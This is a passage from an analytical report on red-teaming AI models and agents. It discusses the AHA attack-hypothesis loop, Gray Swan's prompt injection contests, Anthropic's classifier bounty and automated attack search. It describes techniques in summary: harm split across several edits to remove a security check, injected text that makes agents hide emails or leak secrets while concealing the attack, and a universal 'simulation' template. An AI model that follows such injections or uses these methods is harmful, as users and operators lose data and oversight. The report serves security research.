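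The same team then tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, though it returned on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter. The researchers say the results fit their theory, since OpenAI had trained o1 for reasoning as well as prediction. This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows that researchers can keep a theory of this kind after a disappointing result by adding another training objective to it.

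DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, shows a weaker sign of the same effect. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which R1 decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because it "does not make sense in English". R1 then failed to encode a message with the same kind of cipher. One example cannot show how strong the effect was in R1, and none of these results shows how strong it is in the models of late 2026.

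### A loop that tests hypotheses on agents

People came up with the hypotheses in both of these projects, but *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate them. Most automated methods store successful prompts or attack programs, so when a stored attack fails on a new version of an agent, testers can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack just needs adapting. The paper's system, AHA, instead stores "vulnerability concepts". Each concept describes a mechanism, the *enabling condition* that lets it work, an example attack, the harmful outcome, and a *falsifier*, an observation that would show the explanation to be wrong.

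Mao and colleagues attacked Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. They ran both with models from other companies (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so the results are weak evidence about Claude or GPT models. They also turned off the prompts for human approval of the agents' actions. The test cases came from three benchmarks. In AgentHazard, a malicious user gives the agent a series of instructions. AgentDyn uses prompt injections hidden in the results of the agent's tools, and DTap includes both kinds of attack. They tested every combination of agent, model and benchmark, for 18 settings in total.

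Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. A coordinating model picks a test case. It also decides whether to look for a new mechanism, develop one that has worked, try one on a different kind of task, or retest a doubtful one.
2. A second model writes a hypothesis, stating the mechanism, the actions it expects the agent to take and the falsifier.
3. A third model writes an attack that fits the hypothesis, which it may not change.
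4. The system runs the attack in an isolated environment, and the benchmark's judge decides whether the agent did harm.
5. A model called the reflector reads the record and labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A success through some other mechanism does not count as confirmation.

After every ten rounds, a critic model looks for vague hypotheses, repetitive attacks, neglected categories and attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successes. All these roles run on Claude Opus 4.8 when the target is Claude Code and on GPT-5.5 when it is Codex.

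Committing to a hypothesis before the attack prevents the system from inventing an explanation to fit the result. But this only partly protects the enabling condition, because the reflector doesn't write it down until after seeing what happened.

In one AgentHazard run, the hypothesis was that the agent judges each edit on its own, so it would not notice that several routine edits together removed a mandatory security check from a company's software release process. Under the falsifier, the hypothesis would fail if, for example, the agent refused, made an edit that left the check in force, or recognised the edits' combined purpose. The agent removed the check over six messages, and the reflector marked the hypothesis as confirmed. By the end of the run, the hypothesis had four confirmations and no refutations.

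### The promotion rule

AHA promotes a concept to the set it may reuse only when the concept meets three conditions. It needs at least three confirmations, at least one of them from an attack that the judge counted as successful. With c confirmations and r refutations, it also needs

(c + 1) / (c + r + 2) ≥ 0.6.

The added numbers act like one imaginary confirmation and one imaginary refutation, so a short run of good results cannot produce a perfect score. Inconclusive tests don't affect the score. The table assumes that at least one confirmed attack succeeded.

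| Confirmed | Refuted | Score | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | No, too few confirmations |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 | No, score too low |
| 4 | 2 | 0.63 | Yes |

This rule is easy to meet when attacks often succeed. Against MiniMax in Claude Code, 74% of AHA's AgentHazard attacks succeeded during discovery. At that rate, if the reflector counted every success as confirming a false explanation and every failure as refuting it, the explanation would have a 72% chance of getting at least three confirmations in its first four tests, which is enough for promotion. The rule can screen out unreliable attacks, but it depends on the reflector's judgement to reject a false explanation of a reliable one.

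The reflector rejected many ideas, and AHA recorded 269 refuted approaches alongside 117 promoted concepts. Some of the refuted approaches were successful attacks that had worked for a different reason from the one predicted. But a concept can be useful despite repeated refutations. One promoted concept, with nine confirmations, five refutations and a score of 0.63, produced 31 successes in the final tests, the most of any concept that Mao and colleagues list.

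### What the loop found

The 117 concepts fall into eight families. The largest is claimed authorization, with 29 concepts, followed by harm split across steps, with 23. The others are:

- a harmless stated purpose
- a routine-looking context
- hijacking the agent's task
- forged signs of trust
- manipulating how the outcome is measured
- fiction

The example of the shop customer who invents a manager's approval would belong to the largest family, and the taxonomies of mechanisms already include fiction. AHA also built a separate set of mechanisms for each setting, so the total counts a mechanism once for every setting where it appears. Claimed authorization, for example, appeared in 15 of the 18 settings.

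To test the concepts, Mao and colleagues froze them and used cases that the loop had not seen. For each case, a model chose one concept and wrote a single attack, with no retries. On average, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for AutoRISE, the strongest of the five search baselines, which evolves an attack program. The attacks published with the benchmarks needed no search and succeeded 37.0% of the time, more often than any search baseline. On DTap, they also slightly outperformed AHA.

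The test format favours methods that store general descriptions. A search program that normally adapts to each target could use only one attack from those it had saved. This measures reuse fairly, but it does not show which method would find more failures if all of them could keep searching.

### How much of the gain comes from the hypotheses

Four of the five baselines used Qwen-3.7-Max to generate attacks during discovery, while AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The fifth, AutoRISE, ran on the same models as AHA, so a difference in models does not explain the 14.2-point gap between them.

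Mao and colleagues also reran AHA with Qwen against DeepSeek in Claude Code. The table compares AHA's success rates with those of the best of the four Qwen baselines on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best Qwen baseline | AHA with Qwen | AHA with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% |
| AgentDyn | 23.2% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
| DTap | 52.0% | 53.1% | 59.2% |

With Qwen, AHA's average lead was only 3.9 points, from six more successes in 56 cases on AgentDyn and one more in 98 on DTap. The rerun may understate AHA's advantage, because a stronger model seems to have written the baselines' final attacks. Even so, much of AHA's success in these settings depended on a strong model to form and test the hypotheses.

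Across its nine settings in Claude Code, AHA made 594 attempts during discovery, while AutoRISE, the baseline with the fewest attempts, made 826. Against MiniMax on AgentHazard, however, AutoRISE made only 38 attempts and AHA made 100. These counts don't include running the models that write, check and criticise the hypotheses.

The most direct evidence comes from removing parts of AHA while keeping the models the same. Without the falsifier, AHA promoted attacks based only on the judge's verdict, and success on unseen cases fell by an average of 13.4 points to 33.6%, about the same as AutoRISE. Without repeated confirmation, it fell by 3.9 points. Removing the critic lowered it by 5.8 points on average, but by 17.78 points, or 16 cases out of 90, for MiniMax on AgentHazard in Claude Code. Discovery success in that setting barely changed, from 74.00% to 72.46%, so the critic would have seemed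 useless from discovery results alone. In three other settings, removing the critic slightly improved success on unseen cases.

Hypothesis testing probably adds between 4 and 14 points, depending on the model that runs it and the method it is compared with. The explanations don't have to be true to produce this gain, because removing the falsifier also removed the reflector's check on what the agent had actually done. That check filters out attacks that succeeded by luck and mistakes by the judge, so it could improve the stored attacks even if every stated mechanism were wrong.

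### Repairs as a test of the explanations

If an enabling condition is real, removing it should stop the attack. Mao and colleagues wrote one repair for each family that occurred on AgentHazard. For claimed authorization, the agent's software required independent permission before a privileged action. For harm split across steps, it compared the combined effect of all the changes with what the task allowed. Together, the repairs cut the average attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41.11 percentage points, to 35.0%. The best general defence, a separate model that screens incoming messages, left it at 49.4%.

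This evidence is useful to developers but has some limits. The researchers replayed fixed attacks, so no attacker could adapt to the repairs. The repairs also relied on the system operator's lists of permitted actions and resources, which the screening model did not have. The results cover only attacks, so they do not show how much legitimate work the repairs would block.

They are weaker evidence for the explanations, because requiring independent permission will stop many privileged actions whatever led the agent to attempt them. A better test would apply each repair to the other families' attacks. If the explanations are right, each repair should work much better against its own family of attacks than against the others.

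### When the mechanism may be a story

The main worry about AHA is that a language model proposes the explanation and another copy of the same model judges whether events supported it. The reflector is given only the agent's messages and actions, not the computation that produced them, so it can confirm that an agent deleted a security check but not that the agent "never noticed" the combined effect.

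The falsifiers test the proposed mechanisms less well than their name suggests. In Mao and colleagues' worked examples, they mostly describe ways the attack could fail, such as the agent refusing or checking who is asking. A successful attack therefore counts as confirming the stated mechanism, even though several other mechanisms would explain it equally well.

The security-check concept illustrates this. Part of its hypothesis was that the agent would not object because the edits sent nothing outside the company. On an unseen case, the selecting model used this concept to justify a quite different attack, in which the agent removed no control but added a step that sent secret settings to an outside server. The attack succeeded and counted towards the 47.0%. If anything, this result is evidence against the original explanation, but AHA did not count it as such because it checks mechanisms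 only during discovery.

Predicting where a concept should stop working would be a harder test than explaining the results afterward. AHA calls for a prediction about transfer with each new concept, but Mao and colleagues report how often the transferred attacks succeeded, not how often the predictions were right. Concepts from DTap succeeded in only 7.7% of AgentDyn cases, compared with 25.0% for AgentDyn's own concepts in Claude Code. The researchers suggest that the DTap concepts depended on features that AgentDyn lacks. This may be true, but it would have been more convincing if they had predicted it before running the test.

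The controls in *Jailbroken* are a better example to follow. To test whether splitting the edits matters, a tester could put the same edits in a single message and see whether the agent refuses more often. If the true success rate fell from 75% to 40%, about 30 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AHA averaged between ten and eleven attempts for each concept it promoted, so these 60 runs would be nearly six times as many as the discovery itself took. It would make sense to reserve such controls for explanations that a developer plans to base a repair on. Planting a known fault in a model would allow a stricter check, because testers could see whether the loop identifies the right cause.

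## Open competitions and bug bounties

In an open competition, the organisers specify a forbidden outcome and offer prize money to anyone who can produce it, without needing a theory of why the model fails. A bug bounty is similar, but the company pays for each finding it accepts instead of ranking people against one another. In both cases, the organisers choose which situations people can attack and what feedback they get, and these choices strongly influence what people find.

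### How a competition runs

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in unusual detail. The three-week competition offered $40,000 in prizes and tested 13 models from nine companies, most of them released in 2025.

Each of the competition's 41 scenarios began with a user giving an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails. The agent then read text that an outsider could have written, such as a marketing email, and the contestant wrote part of it. To succeed, the contestant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. In 34 of the scenarios, the agent's reply to the user also had to meet certain criteria, which always included concealing the attack.

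Contestants saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers often wouldn't have this information. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single injected message.

The website replaced the models' names with invented ones that differed for each contestant, so nobody could target a particular company. Most models had between 130 and 160 contestants. Contestants could read the agent's response and revise their attack as often as they liked, and they chose when to ask for a verdict. A program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion. An attack could succeed only if every score was above 7.

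The organisers then removed duplicates, but only when someone had used exactly the same text on the same model in the same scenario. An attack counted as new if one word was changed or if it was used on a different model.

Prize rules affect how much of this repetition contestants produce. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition that divided $171,800 among prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Prizes for quantity reward people who find one trick and use it everywhere. Prizes for speed favour methods that people already know, while a prize for the first break draws people towards targets that nobody has broken. None of these prizes specifically rewards a new kind of attack.

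A flat payment per success would also steer people towards weak models. At the success rates in the 2026 contest, it took about 12 attempts to break the weakest model once and 200 to break the strongest. Contestants would soon notice the difference, even without knowing the models' names.

### What the 2026 contest found

After the removal of duplicates, 464 people had made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648.

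| Denominator | Count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 12.8% |

The rate per submission is higher because contestants had already seen the agent's response and submitted only a quarter of their attempts, presumably the promising ones. A successful attack that nobody submitted counts as a failed attack in the 3.2% figure.

Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main results exclude four of the 41 scenarios, which were part of a pilot round. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%). The comparison isn't quite even, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models ran with reasoning switched on and the rest did not.

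The requirement to conceal the attack lowered all these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. If a shop's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the harm is done whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards, so the 16% is the relevant figure for the shop's owner.

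Dziemian and colleagues used language models to classify the attempts under 27 strategies. Planting fake reasoning, so that the agent appeared to have already decided to act, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, and emotional appeals had the lowest, at 1.6%. Since the average attempt was labeled with about four strategies, these rates don't isolate the effect of any one strategy.

The researchers also looked for universal attacks, which work in many scenarios with only a few words changed. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, linked attacks with very similar numbers, and kept the five groups that spanned at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, each containing a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 of the 13 models.

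One person wrote all 63. Three other people each wrote all of another group, so four people produced four of the five universal attacks. Across the whole contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the attempts, the submissions and the successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for each of the other 414. The 2022 crowd study was similarly uneven, so changing from paid piecework to prizes did not spread the work more widely.

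### Why a straight line can mislead

For every model in the contest, the total number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. These totals count individual failures rather than distinct failure modes, so they can't show that contestants kept finding new weaknesses at the same pace or that the models had an endless supply of them.

Suppose a model has 21 failure modes and 4% of attempts succeed, however long the contest lasts. One failure mode is easy to exploit and accounts for 60% of the successes, and each of the other 20 accounts for 2%.

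| Attempts | Successes | Failure modes found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1,250 | 50 | 13.7 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 18.3 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 20.6 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 21.0 |

Successes rise in a perfectly straight line, but the second 5,000 attempts add 200 successes and less than one failure mode.

Contestants in the real competition appear to have reused attacks. The lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 became much steeper around the time someone discovered a widely applicable template. A developer watching only the total would have seen failures arriving faster, though much of the increase probably came from repeated use of that template.

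The straight lines show that the models remained breakable throughout. To learn whether participants were still finding new weaknesses, the organisers would have to group the successful attacks by failure mode and plot the number of groups over time.

### Transfer between models

In the larger 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts over a month on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Contestants broke every model on every target behaviour at least once, which is why Zou's talk could also report a success rate of 100%. An automated judge gave the first verdicts, and contestants could appeal to human experts. They had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepted an attack, so appeals would mainly have corrected wrongly rejected attacks and left false positives in place.

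Zou and colleagues then ran the attacks that had succeeded on each model against all the others and recorded the success rates in a transfer matrix. Attacks that had succeeded on the more robust models also worked on many others, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, which needed only the harmful request filled in, succeeded on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B, both models from 2024.

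Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern, but more pronounced, when they reran 2,679 successful attacks from the 2026 contest. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training.

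However, the way contestants worked could by itself produce much of this pattern. If a contestant develops an attack on an easy model and then tries it on harder ones, an attack that breaks the hardest model will already have worked on an easier one. The matrix shows which model the researchers took each attack from, but not which model the contestant first broke with it. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of adaptation may inflate the transfer rates.

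Because contestants reuse attacks, the timing of a model's entry also matters. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, when contestants already had weeks of tested attacks to try on it. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against o3.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's bounty on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added classifiers, models that read the user's messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous content. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, here meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

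About 800 people applied to Anthropic's bug bounty, 405 were invited, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They spent around 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the reported attack got the model to answer. Answers were graded against a list of expected facts, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the points that an unguarded model's answer would.

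None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about hours worked.

The payment rule clearly affected what people submitted. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading without really getting around the classifiers. Some contestants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target the weakest part of a system, here the grading. That finding is useful, but part of the $95,000 paid for faults in the grading.

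The bounty also exposed a software error that nobody had planned to look for and that a taxonomy of jailbreaks would probably not include. The error let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged the reply, which made one report look like a complete success until the researchers found the error.

Willison wrote on his weblog at the time that he was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a method that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The payment scale partly answers this objection because it rewarded partial success. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question at the half-detail standard, but the headline result was "no universal jailbreak", which readers could easily have taken to mean that the safeguards had held on every question.

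Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its web post on the same system, gives the results.

| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

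On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four contestants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The count of 339 participants equals the number who got past the first question, so it may leave out people who never did.

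The demonstration and the bounty differed in more than who could enter, so their results don't show that an open crowd beats an invited one. Contestants in the demonstration got an immediate verdict from an automated grader, while those in the bounty mostly got one submission and one retry. The bounty's prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product but presumably harder to break. The demonstration probably used a later version that refused far less.

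Anthropic's later bounty shows how hard it is to measure red-teaming effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes testing with eight questions and the same half-score standard. The researchers counted queries only from people who were refused by the classifiers more than 5% of the time, to exclude customers who were using the free access for something else. This is sensible, but it would also exclude an attacker skilled enough to be refused very rarely.

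### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI used to exclude model behaviour from its bounties. When it launched its security bounty in 2023, it explained that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A company can usually fix a software flaw and check that the fix works, but this is much harder with a jailbreak.

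In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific problems, mainly those involving agents. Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500. The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The announcement gives no results for those campaigns.

A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify for the public programme. This spares reviewers from investigating one-off accidents, but it excludes some serious attacks. An injection that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents if an attacker sent it to 1,000. The rule is also hard to apply reliably with few trials. If reviewers run an attack ten times and require five successes, an attack that works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of qualifying.

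Ordinary security bounties, which pay for flaws in software, offer much more than bounties for safety findings. In the shop's case, such a flaw might let a visitor open another customer's order by changing a number in the web address, without persuading the chatbot of anything. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that OpenAI would pay a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. The $172,000 maximum, which includes bonuses, is 23 times the $7,500 reported for safety findings in March. The maximum security bounty therefore doesn't show how much a company spends on finding failures in its models' behaviour.

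Google has paid bug bounties for some AI findings since late 2023. In the first year, it received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000 in rewards (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's other bounties.

### Diminishing returns and fresh eyes

Research on bounties comes mostly from software security, where companies have run them for longer. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with people who look for flaws. In most programmes, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then declined. On average the rate fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By this formula, a programme receives about 40% as many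 valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth.

Maillart and colleagues explain part of the decline with a simple model of one person's work. After each find, the chance of making another shrinks by a constant factor β, which is less than 1. If the first find is certain, the expected total is

1 + β + β² + ... = 1 / (1 − β).

With β = 0.8, a person finds five bugs on average and has only a 13% chance of finding ten or more. Someone with different skills and habits may quickly find bugs the first person would never have noticed, so the researchers advise companies to keep recruiting new people. They also found that the number of bugs found rose more than proportionally with the number of people enrolled, though products with many bugs may attract more people.

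The decline doesn't prove the software was running out of flaws. Maillart and colleagues found that people moved to newly launched programmes, where some bugs were still easy to find, even though later bugs in older programmes paid more on average.

This pattern looks quite different from the straight lines in the prompt injection contest, probably in large part because of the payment rules. A security bounty normally pays only for the first report of each flaw, which the company then fixes, so the total is close to a count of distinct flaws. In the contest, the models stayed the same and one trick could succeed hundreds of times, with every success added to the total.

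Higher rewards can change what people look for. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's decision in July 2024 to raise its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. It compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports of bugs in the most sensitive products also became more common. The total number of bugs reported rose by about 37%, but tests to isolate the effect of the new rewards on that total were inconclusive.

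The number of newcomers each month hardly changed. The additional high-value bugs came from experienced participants who switched to harder targets and from a few very productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who respond to pay, from users who happen to notice a bug and report it regardless of the reward. If they are right, a company that pays more gets better attackers rather than more of them.

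The improvement was expensive. For bugs that reviewers rated as high or critical in severity, the average reward rose by 230% and the number found by 55%. That is an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price, of 0.24. Those averages imply that Google's monthly spending on these bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, for five to six more bugs a month. Each additional bug cost roughly $17,000, more than twice the new average reward, because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway.

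Wang and colleagues did not see similar increases in two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same, but they don't rule out other causes. They ended the main study in 2024 to avoid the effect of AI tools, which soon changed the number and quality of reports.

### Too many reports

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty for open-source software. Google attributed this to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Reports about attacks on the software supply chain remain eligible, and Google plans an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google had already warned in March about reports of invented bugs and of real but unimportant ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

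The difficulty is triage, or deciding which reports deserve attention. A plausible report now takes almost no effort to write, but an expert still has to spend time checking it. Suppose each report takes half an hour to check. If one in five is valid, the company spends two and a half hours for every valid finding. If AI tools multiply the invalid reports until only one in 100 is valid, it spends 50 hours.

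Other programmes have tried to shift this burden back to the people who send reports. The software company Nextcloud stopped paying rewards and now accepts AI-assisted reports only if the sender has checked them by hand and can supply screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Google has asked for short reports built around a reproducer, a test case that makes the bug occur, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Reproducers work less well for model failures, because the same input may trigger a failure once and then not on the next nine tries.

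Even with every false report filtered out, a bug bounty can turn up more real flaws than developers can fix. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, paused in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI had increased discoveries beyond what open-source projects had the capacity to fix. A red team that sends a developer 8,648 successful attacks creates the same problem unless it first groups them by failure mode.

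### Do crowds bring diversity?

The argument for using a crowd is that many people will try things no small team would think of. For example, the best performer in Gray Swan's original competition was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn, and Anthropic's bounty exposed a software error unrelated to the method of attack.

However, a contest has far fewer independent sources of attempts than it has participants. Even if the 50 most active people in the 2026 contest had contributed equally, two attempts picked at random would have come from the same person as often as in a contest with only 64 equal contributors. Their contributions were probably less even, which would make the equivalent number lower. Contestants also don't work independently, because they know many of the same published techniques. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this as a reason why different people may have arrived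 at similar templates.

The organisers' choice of scenarios also limits what a contest can find. Contestants in the 2026 contest could choose their words, but not the harmful action, the place where they inserted the text or the task the agent was doing. They could discover a new way to make an agent hide an email, but not a failure in a situation the organisers hadn't considered. A contest with fixed scenarios therefore resembles a taxonomy of harms with the attack methods left open. The crowdworkers of 2022 had more freedom, but often used it to repeat easy attacks.

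Gray Swan relaunched its Arena in October 2026 with a prompt injection contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the total for the earlier prompt injection contest, and released new scenarios every week until early November. These should help with both problems, since they give people fresh situations to explore and make old templates less reliable.

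The supply of attackers may be a greater constraint. Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract newcomers. If Wang and colleagues' findings carry over to contests, larger prizes alone would mostly draw more effort from people who are already skilled.

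Organisers who want variety could pay less for each further success from the same group of attacks and reserve part of the prize money for attacks that fit no existing group. They would then have to judge novelty as well as success, quickly enough to give contestants useful feedback. Contestants would probably learn to disguise old attacks as new ones, much as participants in Anthropic's bounty learned to collect points from the grader.

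## Automated search for attacks

Gray Swan's difficulty in finding skilled attackers is one reason to automate the search for attacks. A search program needs no prize money, but its score affects the results much as a prize rule does. The program produces more of the attacks that raise the score, whether or not they reveal anything new.

Most automated searches repeat four steps. For the shop's chatbot, one round might go like this:

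1. Propose: the program writes a message in which a customer claims that a manager approved a late refund.
2. Query: it sends the message to the chatbot and records the reply.
3. Score: a judge rates the reply, perhaps 0 for a refusal and 1 for a refund.
4. Update: the program uses the score to change what it proposes next.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a recent version of automated attack search with four separate parts: a goal generator, an attacker, a target and a scorer. Search methods differ most in the update step.

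| Method | What the update changes |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Nothing; the program keeps successful attacks and discards the rest |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacking model, which becomes more likely to write high-scoring attacks |
| Evolutionary search | A stored collection of attacks, from which the program makes altered copies |
| Program-writing agents | The code that generates the attacks |

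Sampling keeps the original attacker's full variety, but most of its attempts fail. The other methods focus on attacks that have already worked, and can easily lose too much variety.

### How a search collapses onto one pattern

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Gopher also wrote the attacks, and a smaller model classified whether the replies were offensive. The researchers first gave Gopher the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled 500,000 different questions from it. The smaller model classified the replies to 18,444 of these questions (3.7%) as offensive.

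The same loop found other failures when given a different prompt and scorer. A text-matching rule found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, some of them real numbers that the chatbot gave as its own. One offensive joke the chatbot told appeared 546 times in its training text, which points to a probable fault in that text.

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of questions succeeded, over ten times the original rate. But 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Similar questions were already in the original sample, and training made them dominate. Most of the failures the trained attacker produced may therefore have belonged to one failure mode.

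This collapse happens because the reward is averaged over all the attacker's questions. The average is highest when the attacker asks only its most successful question. A question that succeeds less often lowers the average, even if it would reveal a different weakness.

To limit the collapse, Perez and colleagues penalised the attacker for moving too far from the original model's way of writing. In a simplified version of this trade-off, the best strategy gives each kind of question a share of the total that follows

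new share ∝ original share × e^(reward / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose ten kinds of question start out equally common, and one earns a reward of 2 while the others earn 1. The best kind grows from 10% of the questions to 23% when β is 1, to 45% when β is 0.5 and to 94% when β is 0.2. The penalty preserves existing variety but cannot add any. A kind of question that the original model never writes has a share of zero, and multiplying zero by any reward leaves it at zero.

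The researchers also compared their questions with 2,598 that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. With a slightly stronger penalty, the trained attacker's questions were about as varied and successful as the human ones. More of the human questions were themselves offensive, at 36% compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. This suggests that the program found things people had missed, but new phrases don't necessarily reveal new kinds of failure, and half a million questions will include phrases that a smaller dataset doesn't contain. The judge was also trained on the human dataset, so it may have been less accurate on the generated questions.

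Collapse still happens with newer models and training methods. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against a Phi-4-mini defender, which was learning to refuse the successful attacks. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average, with no reward for variety. Across three runs, the success rate of the attacker's first attempts against the original defender rose from 4% or less to 58–85%, while the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request fell by 37–39%. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

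The three runs differed only in their random choices, yet one ended with 79% of its successes in that family and another with 32%. In two runs variety rose at first, so an early check would have been falsely reassuring. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Attacks grew longer during training, which affects the measure, and comparing attacks of similar length reduces the fall to about 30%. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that variety had dropped below the target, which may exaggerate the result.

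### Keeping the best attack in every cell

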